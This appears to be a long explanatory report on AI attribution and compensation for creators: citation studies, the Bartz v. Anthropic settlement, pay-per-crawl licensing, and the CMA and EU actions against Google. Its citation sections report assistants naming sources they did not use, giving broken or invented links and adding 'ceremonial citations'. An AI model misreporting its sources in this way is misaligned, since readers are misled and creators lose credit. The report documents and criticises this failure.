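The gap can also overstate how much credit is missing. Strauss and colleagues assumed that every page in a log was relevant, but a model may receive ten pages and use two. The mechanic isn't owed credit for a page the model didn't use. A better test would be to remove one uncited page at a time, regenerate the answer several times and check whether it changes.

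Still, the companies could clearly give more credit if they wanted to. Two models answered each question, so the researchers could measure how many more links an assistant gave for each extra page it read. The figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, which means ten extra pages added roughly two links in the worst version and four or five in the best, both of them versions of Sonar. Versions from the same company differed much more than companies did, which suggests that the number of links depends on how a company sets up its product.

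Strauss and colleagues want every assistant to provide a standard record of the pages it retrieved, with a relevance score for each. A mechanic with her own web page could then check whether an assistant had scored her page highly but not linked to it.

### Finding the original article

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the article a news excerpt came from. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to all eight tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the study as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

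The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Grok 3 linked to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers, and more than half of Gemini's answers had invented or broken links.

The researchers chose only excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original article within its first three results, so the comparison favours Google. They ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to identify a passage they already have. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, and in those cases the right response was to say that the article could not be identified. Still, an assistant that names the wrong article when given its exact words will probably do no better at identifying the source of a method it has reworded.

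Partnerships with AI companies did not guarantee credit either. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had one with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper and did not link to it.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a test closer to everyday use. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

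They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were the most common cause, with significant problems in 31%. These included links that did not support a claim, missing links and false statements about where information came from. The rate varied greatly:

| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
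| Perplexity | 15% |

Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and 54% contained claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. One answer attributed its information to NPR, the American public radio network, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR.

The wording of the questions may have made this worse. Each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by mentioning the broadcaster without using its reports. Most people don't make such requests, but some do ask for Inspired Taste recipes by name, and the Gallaghers describe the same kind of false credit.

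Errors in AI summaries could harm the sources they name. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### What has improved

The first sign of progress came within 2025. The BBC had run a similar test before it joined the EBU's, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU's figures are still in use: Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted them in July. Most newer evidence comes from studies with different questions, so it gives only a rough comparison:

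| | Strauss and colleagues, 2025 | Studies from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or GPT answers with no web search | 24% | 2% |
| Gemini answers with no web search | 34% | 56% |
| ChatGPT or GPT answers with no link | 25% | 31% |
| Gemini answers with no link | 92% | 16% |

The 2026 figures for searching come from *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with questions about products and services in Italy. The figures for links come from Chen and Koudas, who used small, cheap versions of the models. Gemini's fall from 92% to 16% is large enough to suggest that it really does link more often now. ChatGPT's small rise may only mean that the cheap version searches less than GPT-5.5.

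Links also work more often. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with sources. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94–100% of the links opened, and 81–96% led to a page on the right topic. The task was easier than the Tow Center's because the models could choose which pages to cite, but Gemini's links have probably improved a lot.

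The cited pages often did not support the claims that the reports attributed to them. The share of supported claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even a working link can therefore credit an author with a claim they did not make.

These scores may be a little low because the researchers assumed that a link at the end of a passage applied to every unlinked sentence before it, including some that the model may have written from general knowledge. Another AI model did the checking, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions.

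In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Chatbots with web access also don't always use it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) cites a test by Wired in which some assistants gave wildly wrong answers about the American capture of Venezuela's president, which was in the news.

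### Popular websites and niche ones

Google's AI features cite less popular websites than its ordinary search does. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 searches in December 2025 and compared the ordinary results with the sources of AI Overviews and Gemini. They counted how many came from the world's 1,000 most popular websites:

| | Share of all sources | Share of first-placed sources |
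|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| AI Overviews | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 32.6% |

One possible reason is that many large publishers block the crawler that Google uses for Gemini, which leaves more room for other sites. But Grossman and colleagues still found a preference for less popular sites after allowing for blocking. This preference helps the mechanic, whose page has a better chance of coming first among an AI Overview's sources than among ordinary results.

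ChatGPT, by contrast, tends to use popular websites. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) ranked websites by popularity, with 1 as the most popular. The median source ranked 1,124 for OpenAI's GPT with web search, 2,352 for ordinary Google results and 5,647 for Sonar. Chen and Koudas likewise found that ChatGPT is more likely to use websites its model was trained on information about.

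ChatGPT cites small sites, but it rarely cites any one of them. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 websites received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, while 83% of the websites it cited got only one or two. A site that gets a link may soon lose it. Chen and Koudas compared which pages of a website ChatGPT cited most in different fortnights. Neighbouring fortnights shared 40% of the variation, but fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14%.

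A link to an obscure website doesn't always help a small creator. *Synthetic Sources?* checked cited pages for AI-written text and classified all 62 pages from one website as highly likely to be AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes. If a site like that has rewritten a small creator's article, an assistant may credit the site instead of the creator.

### Does a known name help?

Monaco and colleagues studied brands, which are easier to track than authors. They repeatedly asked three assistants 80 shopping questions and collected 19,200 answers. The most popular fifth of brands got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and links as the average brand. Web search barely changed this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 when the assistants could not search the web, and in 0.89 more when they could.

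Part of the explanation is that a model can include names from its training data in its searches. For travel questions, GPT's first search included 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned, but only 7% of the least popular.

Popular brands may also have better products, so an experiment tested the effect of changing only the names. Four models ranked five product pages, one of which had either its real brand and product name or invented ones, with otherwise identical text. That page's average rank was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with the invented ones. Rewriting the page to appeal to AI models moved it by only about 0.02 places.

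In the experiment, however, little-known real brands did better than invented ones and about as well as famous ones. The study did not test whether this applies to authors. If it does, the mechanic may not need to be famous, and it might be enough for her name to have appeared in the model's training data. Someone who started a website last month, too recently to be in that data, would be worse off.

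### Originals and copies

The Tow Center gives the clearest examples of AI assistants linking to a copy instead of the original. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version cited authorised copies on other sites for three of the newspaper's ten excerpts. The free version cited an unauthorised copy. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, so ChatGPT linked to a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News.

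In Radio-Canada's part of the EBU study, 58% of the sources that ChatGPT cited were Wikipedia pages. CBC, Radio-Canada's English-language counterpart, pointed out that Wikipedia often relies on journalists' reports, sometimes without clear credit, and wanted assistants to link to those reports directly. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) found that Wikipedia was the most-cited website in 11 of 12 languages.

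An assistant may also name the original maker but link to someone else. Monaco and colleagues checked where the brand names in the answers they studied came from, and 36% appeared only on other companies' pages. An answer like this would credit the mechanic, but any readers who clicked would go to the magazine.

None of these studies measured how often assistants link to a copy instead of a small creator's original. Researchers could take a few hundred articles by small creators that larger sites have summarised, ask assistants about the methods in them, and count the links to the originals and to the summaries. They would need to confirm who published first, which is easier for dated articles than for recipes or puzzles.

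### How many sources should an answer show?

Assistants differ greatly in how many sources they show, and the count depends on what researchers include:

| | Links in the answer (Chen and Koudas) | Sources per answer (Monaco and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or GPT | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemini | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | 9.0 |

Perplexity's two figures probably differ so much because it returns a separate list of everything its search found along with the text. Chen and Koudas counted only links in the text, and 96% of Perplexity's answers had none.

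Grossman and colleagues examined a version of AI Overviews that had about nine sources but displayed only three until the user clicked "Show all" or a link icon. Anthropic offers developers a feature for Claude that, as Onweller and colleagues note, identifies the exact passage behind each citation. This makes citations much easier to check, but the feature works only with the documents the model receives, so it cannot credit an author whose page the search missed. OpenAI told CJR that ChatGPT helps people find good material through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", and that it had worked with publishers to make its links more accurate.

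Listing every page an assistant has read would be fairest to the people who made those pages, but it can mislead readers. When asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three in its answer. Its nine sources for an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico included a report on a mumps outbreak. Finland's broadcaster, Yle, called references "ceremonial citations" when they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

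The attribution gap is therefore a poor target by itself. An assistant that reads ten pages can close the gap by linking to all ten, even if it used only four. The mechanic would get one of the ten links, but a reader couldn't tell that the method was hers.

Reading more pages can also make the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on search tool uses from 2 to 150 per report, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that were supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too much material, although the longer searches may also have led to more ambitious reports. Readers are unlikely to catch these mistakes, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

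A sensible compromise would be to put a few well-checked links in the text and a full list behind a button, with the pages the model used listed separately from those it found but didn't use. An assistant could also name the maker in the sentence when the name is on the page. Adding the mechanic's name to a sentence such as "A bicycle mechanic's method uses two cable ties" would make it no harder to read, and would credit her even among people who never open a link.

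## The Anthropic book settlement and which authors it paid

A link in an AI answer gives an author credit but rarely any money. Many authors have sued for payment, and their biggest success so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated books. In July 2026, a federal judge in California gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, which pays about $3,100 per covered book. Anthropic had downloaded roughly 7 million files, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works. Many authors get nothing because nobody registered their copyright in time.

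### What the judge decided in June 2025

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded about 5 million files from Library Genesis (LibGen) and 2 million from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), two online collections of pirated books. It had also bought and scanned printed books.

Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately. He summarised his decisions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025):

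| What Anthropic did | Was it fair use? |
|---|---|
| Copied the three authors' books to train language models | Yes |
| Scanned printed books it had bought, to save space and search them | Yes |
| Downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in its own library | No, on the evidence so far |

Only the third point exposed Anthropic to damages. In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors represent other owners of the pirated books and set a trial for December, but the two sides agreed on settlement terms in August. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out that the class claims covered only piracy, so the ruling on training applies only to Bartz, Graeber and Johnson.

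Under Alsup's reasoning, AI companies have a cheap alternative to piracy. If the bicycle mechanic sells her repair manual in print, a company could buy one copy, scan it and train on it, and she would earn only the profit from that sale.

### Which books qualified

A book had to pass four tests:

1. Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen in June 2021 or from PiLiMi in the summer of 2022. Finding a book in LibGen today doesn't prove this, because the collection has changed since then.
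2. It has an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published book, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
3. Someone registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
4. That registration also came before Anthropic's download or within three months of first publication.

Lawyers for the authors used Anthropic's files to compile a Works List of the books that qualified for the settlement. A book missing from the list is not covered, even if it should have qualified.

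An author owns the copyright in a book as soon as she writes it, even without registering it. But American law allows statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, only to owners who registered in time. These damages range from $750 to $150,000 for each work, or as little as $200 if the copier reasonably believed the copying was legal. Other owners must prove an actual loss, which for one pirated copy could be little more than the price of the book. The separate five-year limit exists because courts presume that a registration certificate is correct, including the owner's name, if the book was registered within five years of publication. That makes half a million ownership claims much easier to handle together.

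Suppose the mechanic self-published her manual as an ebook in March 2019 and never registered the copyright. In the same month, a cycling coach published a training guide with a small publisher, which registered the copyright in May. Anthropic downloaded both books from LibGen in June 2021 and stored them in the same library.

| | Mechanic's manual | Coach's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded by Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
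| ISBN or ASIN | Yes | Yes |
| Registered within five years | No | Yes |
| Registered before the download or within three months of publication | No | Yes |
| Payment for the book | $0 | About $3,127 |

The coach probably has to give half of that to the publisher. If the mechanic had registered her manual in 2020, she would have kept the whole $3,127, because she has no publisher. Registering in 2023, after chatbots became popular, would have been too late to pass the fourth test, though still within the five-year limit.

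The registration rule made the case manageable, but it is a poor way to tell who was wronged, because Anthropic took both books in the same way.

### The books left out

The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* gives the settlement FAQ's breakdown of the 7 million files. About 3 million were duplicates and 2.5 million were works in other languages, which leaves about 1.5 million works in English. The final list is about a third that long, so roughly a million English works fell outside the class, along with nearly all of those in other languages.

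Some authors missed out because their publisher failed to register their book, as many publishing contracts require. They discovered this only when they searched the Works List. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a post on a blog that warns writers about bad deals, reports that Macmillan took responsibility and promised to pay its affected authors what they would have received. Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had done the same. An author whose publisher refuses to pay may be able to sue it for breach of contract.

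Contributors to anthologies will probably get nothing, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). The publisher's registration usually covers the selection and arrangement of the stories but not the stories themselves, and a short story rarely has its own ISBN. Translators who worked for a single fee don't qualify, though those who earn royalties can.

Group registration caused another problem. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes an objection from an author who had registered more than 40 books under one number. The settlement counts them as one work. At $3,127 per book, she would have been due more than $125,000.

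Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, rejected all requests to add books. She reasoned in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that owners of books missing from the list had given up nothing and could still sue. The mechanic can still sue, but without statutory damages she would almost certainly spend more on a lawyer than she could win.

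### What each book earns

Dividing $1.5 billion by the 482,460 listed works gives a gross sum of $3,109 each. The novelist Courtney Milan worked out the net amount in posts reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026):

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
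| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377,538,692 |
| For each of 440,490 claimed works | $3,127 |

The net sum is slightly higher than the gross one because nobody claimed about 42,000 of the works, and their share goes to everyone else. Martínez-Olguín also cut the lawyers' fees. The lawyers had first asked for $300 million, and the difference between that and what they received comes to about $450 per claimed work.

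Claims covered 54% of the works on 19 March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, and 91.3% by mid-April. Fewer than 10% of eligible people typically file claims in a class action. The Authors Guild calculated that the payment would have been about $4,876 per work if claims had stopped at 54%. In May, Courthouse News reported about 448,000 claimed works, which would lower the payment to roughly $3,075 per work before interest.

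The rate is based on works, though, and a work counts as claimed even if only its publisher filed a form. Lea Bishop, a law professor who objected to the settlement, wanted the court to find out how many authors had filed claims. She feared that publishers would collect money that authors had not claimed.

Authors and publishers usually split the payment for a book evenly if the publishing contract is still in force. Two co-authors who split with a publisher would each get about $780. Textbooks have no standard split, and an author who has recovered the rights to a book keeps the whole payment. Writer Beware estimated that Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the settlement list, would receive about $21 million. Many authors resented the publishers' share because they saw themselves as the main victims of the piracy. One reader of the Writer Beware blog replied that half is far more than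 an author's usual royalty.

Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, reported that the first payments were due in the first half of November. They were later postponed to the week of 23 November, according to the settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The first instalment is $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. The rest depends on a last payment from Anthropic, due within 30 days of its stock market listing in November. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, estimates the second instalment at about $930.

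Payment for a work is delayed if the split is disputed. In *Anthropic Settlement*, Powers (2026) complained in October that the administrator still listed seven of her works as disputed, although she and her publisher had both confirmed that they agreed.

### What the money was for

The payments settle claims that Anthropic pirated and copied these books. Alsup wrote that the case concerned "AI inputs, not AI outputs". Authors can still sue over text that Claude produces, and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, except those it is legally required to keep.

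The settlement does not require Claude to name authors or link to their books, and it pays no continuing royalty. One objector asked for source attribution in Anthropic's outputs, and others wanted new licensing schemes. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the settlement's scope. Bartz and her fellow authors had sued over unpaid copies, whereas missing credit was central to the programmers' case against GitHub.

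Each book earns the same amount because Anthropic pirated them all. A bestseller gets no more than an obscure handbook, whether or not a model learned anything from either. Alsup found that Anthropic had copied some of the pirated books for training, but Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Both could be true if it used the books only for models that it never released. The Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) may therefore be wrong to describe the books as "used to train Claude".

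### Was it a good deal?

The settlement was probably a good deal for an author whose book qualified. The payment is about four times the $750 minimum, which is also the most common award in copyright cases. Winning at trial was uncertain, and Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision that let the authors sue as a group. If the court had agreed, few writers could have afforded to sue over one book.

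Several objectors compared the $3,127 payment with the maximum award of $150,000 per book. Leaving aside legal costs and years of delay, an author would need a 2% chance of winning $150,000, or a 31% chance of winning $10,000, to match the payment on average. But courts rarely award the maximum, especially when a case involves many works. Awarding it for every book on the list would have come to $72 billion, and a judge could have reduced such a verdict.

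One author also objected that the settlement showed AI companies it was cheaper to steal books and settle later than to license them. That depends on what a licence would have cost, but $1.5 billion is a lot to pay for books Anthropic could often have bought for a few dollars each. The settlement deters piracy much more than it deters training. Some authors see the payout as small compensation for the continuing threat from AI companies, according to *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026). The settlement did not remove that threat, because Alsup had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use.

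Bishop also argued that publishers had no right to a share of the settlement money and had shaped the plan for distributing it. The court treated publishers as owners because an exclusive licence to publish a book gives them legal ownership of the publishing right. Martínez-Olguín overruled Bishop's objection and all the others.

### Lawsuits since the settlement

Rights holders withdrew only 1,802 works from the class, but some who withdrew are now suing for more. Writer Beware counts 100 authors and publishers in a group of joined lawsuits, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel. The authors who filed the first of these suits, against Anthropic and several other AI companies, want juries to set separate awards of up to $150,000 per work. A large verdict would suggest that the class settled for too little, at least for authors who could find a lawyer to take their case.

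Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed for a share of the lawyers' fees from the settlement. A class member filed a third appeal on 31 August, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books, but the court told her to refile it in the proper form.

The settlement has not yet helped authors who didn't register their copyrights. It doesn't bind other AI companies or the judges hearing cases against them, so another court could still decide that training itself infringes copyright. Even then, authors who hadn't registered in time could not claim statutory damages.

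The clearest change for small authors is that copyright registration now has an obvious cash value. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* calls this the first time the average writer will benefit substantially from registering. If the mechanic registers her next manual within three months of publishing it, she can seek statutory damages from any company that pirates it. Her web articles would still be excluded from a class like this one because they have no ISBN.

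## Charging AI crawlers for access

The Anthropic settlement paid authors for books that the company had copied years earlier. Website owners can now ask AI companies to pay before their crawlers copy anything. This could suit the bicycle mechanic better than the settlement did, because her web articles don't need an ISBN or copyright registration. But she has little bargaining power, and she can't charge Google, which takes more visits away from her site than any other company.

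### How pay-per-crawl works

Cloudflare delivers pages and blocks attacks for about a fifth of all websites, so it can stop a crawler before it reaches a page. On 1 July 2025 it began a private trial of a system called pay per crawl. The system uses "402 Payment Required", an error code that the web's designers reserved for payments in the 1990s but hardly anyone had used since.

An AI company that wants to pay opens a Cloudflare account and connects it to Stripe, a payment processor. Its crawler must also sign its requests cryptographically, which stops other people from crawling at the company's expense. Suppose the mechanic charges 1 cent a page. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* describes the exchange that follows:

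1. The crawler requests her article on buckled wheels.
2. Cloudflare replies with the 402 code and the price, $0.01.
3. The crawler repeats the request and offers exactly $0.01.
4. Cloudflare sends the article, along with a record of the charge.

A crawler can also send a maximum price with its request. If the maximum is 2 cents, it gets the article and is charged 1 cent, but if the maximum is half a cent, it gets another 402. Cloudflare handles the billing. Its *Introducing pay per crawl* explains that owners can set a flat price for each request, in which case a crawler pays the same for the mechanic's best article as for her contact page.

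A writer who charges AI crawlers one cent per visit earns nothing more if the AI company then uses her article in a million answers, and the payment doesn't oblige the company to name her.

The system works best with crawlers that identify themselves, because a crawler that imitates an ordinary browser gets the page free unless Cloudflare detects it. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers this way, which Perplexity disputed.

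### Licence terms that software can read

Most websites have a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site's owner add licence terms in a standard format that crawlers can read. Plagiarism Today's *AI Licensing Comparison* (2025) lists Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Quora among the companies that launched RSL in September 2025. Version 1.0 followed on 10 December.

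A site owner can charge each time a crawler fetches a page, or each time an AI model uses the page in an answer. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) calls the second method "pay per inference". An owner can also require credit instead of payment. In an example from the RSL Collective, the non-profit behind the RSL standard, anyone may reuse a site's content for free if they give visible credit and a working link to the original.

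That licence would suit a hobbyist who only wants to be known for her work. It resembles the MIT licence for software but is probably weaker in practice. An AI company needs the programmer's permission to copy code, but it may not need the mechanic's permission to explain the cable-tie method in new words, because copyright doesn't cover the method.

For someone whose page AI systems use constantly, payment per answer would be fairer than payment per crawl, but it is harder to check. The mechanic can count crawls in her own server's records, but only the AI company knows how many answers used her article. She would have to trust its count or rely on an auditor.

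RSL cannot by itself stop a crawler that ignores the terms. The owner needs a service such as Cloudflare to block it, or a court to enforce the licence. RSL and Cloudflare's system can work together. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare expands 402 payment protocol for AI crawler communication*, Cloudflare has let website owners write their own 402 replies since August 2025, and these can tell a crawler what licence the owner offers.

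According to UBC Wiki, the RSL Collective also plans to negotiate on behalf of publishers and creators. It is modeled on ASCAP, the American society that licenses songs for thousands of songwriters at once. Collective bargaining could help small sites a lot, but competitors who agree on a price can break competition law. ASCAP has operated under a court decree since 1941, and a federal judge can set its fees if ASCAP and a customer disagree.

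Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) warns that pay-to-crawl systems could shut out researchers, teachers and cultural institutions, and could give too much power to new gatekeepers. Cloudflare is an obvious candidate to become one. Website owners can let chosen crawlers in for free, but a mechanic with a website is unlikely to know which of the hundreds of crawlers belong to universities.

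### Who is paying

AI companies pay for some content, mostly through private contracts with large publishers. OpenAI has a deal with News Corp, and Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

There seems to be no public record of how much AI companies have paid through pay-per-crawl or RSL, or of any small site that has earned a useful sum from either. Cloudflare's guide for AI companies explains how to pay but doesn't name any company that pays.

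The RSL Collective (2025) announced that more than 1,500 media organisations, brands and technology companies had endorsed its standard. Publishers have good reason to endorse a system that would pay them, so this number is a poor guide to how much money they will receive. When RSL launched, no leading AI company had promised to honour it. Cloudflare could clear up much of the doubt about its own system by publishing how many sites received money last month and how much the median site received.

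### What the mechanic would have to charge

Suppose the mechanic loses $40 a month in advertising income to AI answers, which is within the range estimated earlier. If AI crawlers fetch 10,000 pages from her site each month, she would need $40 ÷ 10,000 = $0.004, or 0.4 cents, per page to make up the loss.

This price sounds low, and may even be below the minimum Cloudflare allows, which Godberry Studios, a seller of web-scraping tools, gives as 1 cent. At 1 cent a page, she would break even if crawlers paid for 4,000 pages and skipped the other 6,000.

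Whether they would pay depends on what else they could read. Suppose an AI company would pay up to 2 cents for a decent page about buckled wheels. The cycling magazine that summarised the mechanic's article offers one free. Her own page is slightly better, so it is worth 2.1 cents. The company gains only 0.1 cents by choosing her page over the free one, so it won't pay more than that:

| | Price per page | Income from 10,000 pages |
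|---|---|---|
| Price that replaces her lost visits | 0.4 cents | $40 |
| Most the AI company will pay | 0.1 cents | $10 |
| Possible Cloudflare minimum | 1 cent | $0, because the crawler goes to the magazine |

She would do better if the magazine also charged. If it charged 1 cent, the AI company would pay her up to 1.1 cents. But if twenty cycling websites explain the method, they can undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of sending a page, which is almost nothing.

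The RSL Collective could stop its members from undercutting one another, but an AI company might not need to pay them if it can find one good free page outside the group. There will usually be one, since many people write about subjects such as bicycles for fun and Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its articles.

If the AI company can answer the question from the magazine's page, the mechanic loses those readers whether or not she lets its crawler in. She would therefore still be better off accepting a price of 0.1 cents, if Cloudflare allowed it, even though it covers only a quarter of her loss.

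Sites without close substitutes are in a much stronger position to charge. A newspaper with an exclusive story can charge for it, at least until other newspapers summarise it. The mechanic might also be able to charge for something she keeps up to date, such as monthly test results for new wheels. She would have more trouble charging for the explanation that made her known, because other people have already retold it.

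### The crawler she can't charge

Google uses the same crawler to build its search index and to collect pages for AI Overviews. If the mechanic demands payment from that crawler, Google can't index her pages and they disappear from its search results.

The creator in the earlier example still gets about 8,330 visits a month from Google after losing some to the summaries. At $9 to $31 per thousand visits, they bring in $75 to $258 in advertising income, and some of the visitors buy her manual. She would risk losing that income and those sales to recover $40.

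Even much bigger publishers have failed to get paid by withholding their content. In 2014 Axel Springer, Germany's largest newspaper publisher, stopped Google from showing extracts from several of its websites unless it paid. Visits from Google's search results fell by about 40% and those from Google News by about 80%. After two weeks, Axel Springer let Google show the extracts again without paying.

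Many publishers have therefore asked regulators to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. The mechanic could then let in the search crawler and charge the AI crawler.

### What Britain has ordered

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in October 2025 that Google was powerful enough in search to need special rules. On 3 June 2026 it imposed some on Google's use of websites in AI. The rules protect anyone who makes content available on the web, so they cover a one-person site as well as a newspaper. As the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains, Google must:

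- let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers and out of the training of its AI models
- not lower the ranking of sites that do so
- tell publishers how often people see and click on their pages in Google's AI search features
- take reasonable steps to credit pages clearly and accurately in AI answers, and give users a clear way to reach them.

Most of this came into force on 3 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. Google has until March 2027 to let owners withdraw single pages. Google objected that it would have to crawl sites constantly to do this, but the CMA had seen no evidence for that.

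PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that the opt-out Google announced on the day of the CMA's decision leaves every site included unless the owner changes the setting, and that the setting applies to a whole property, usually a whole website. Control over single pages would be more useful to the mechanic, because she could withhold the article that competes most directly with her manual and leave in the others, which might win her a few visitors.

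The rules don't require Google to remove what its models have already learned. They bar Google from paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but still allow it to use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages. Publishers objected to this exception because the legal status of some of those datasets is unclear. The CMA replied that such datasets are available to everyone.

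The rule on accurate credit could help food bloggers like the Gallaghers, whose name Google has put on recipes they never wrote. But it would apply directly only in Britain, and the CMA decided against a special complaints procedure for wrong credit. Adam Gallagher had asked Google for such a procedure.

The CMA also considered separate crawlers, which the BBC, Cloudflare and others thought would be a better remedy than an opt-out. Cloudflare sells a system for charging crawlers, so it would benefit from separation. Google said separation would be expensive and would not benefit consumers. The CMA concluded that both remedies would work about equally well and that better controls were more proportionate.

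This reasoning is sound if the aim is to let publishers refuse access, but less convincing if they want to sell it. The CMA accepted that separate crawlers might help outside marketplaces, but an opt-out doesn't let the mechanic quote Google a price.

The decision does not require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, and it will bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if necessary. The threat of leaving looks weak so far, since almost none of the sites Liu studied had left AI Overviews. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* warns that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features. That is a serious loss, since AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*.

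### The European investigation

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the European Union, opened a formal investigation of Google on 9 December 2025. It had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

The Commission is investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether it gives itself access to their work that rival AI developers can't get. The European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* shows that the case also covers Google's YouTube, where many small creators publish. DW quotes the Commission's complaint that people cannot upload a video without letting Google use the data, and that Google does not pay them for it. YouTube's rules bar rival developers from training on the same videos. The opt-out from AI Overviews doesn't address the YouTube part of the case.

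In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the replies could determine the outcome, and that Google may face a large fine if its proposal falls short.

In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million in a separate case about nine of its search services. That decision did not cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

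In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026), competition law researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that regulators are addressing the wrong problem. They distinguish between two kinds of power that Google has: it can dictate terms to publishers because they depend on it, and it can decide where its users go next. An opt-out addresses the first. They argue that the real harm to competition comes from the second, because Google uses AI Overviews to keep visitors who would otherwise have gone to publishers' sites.

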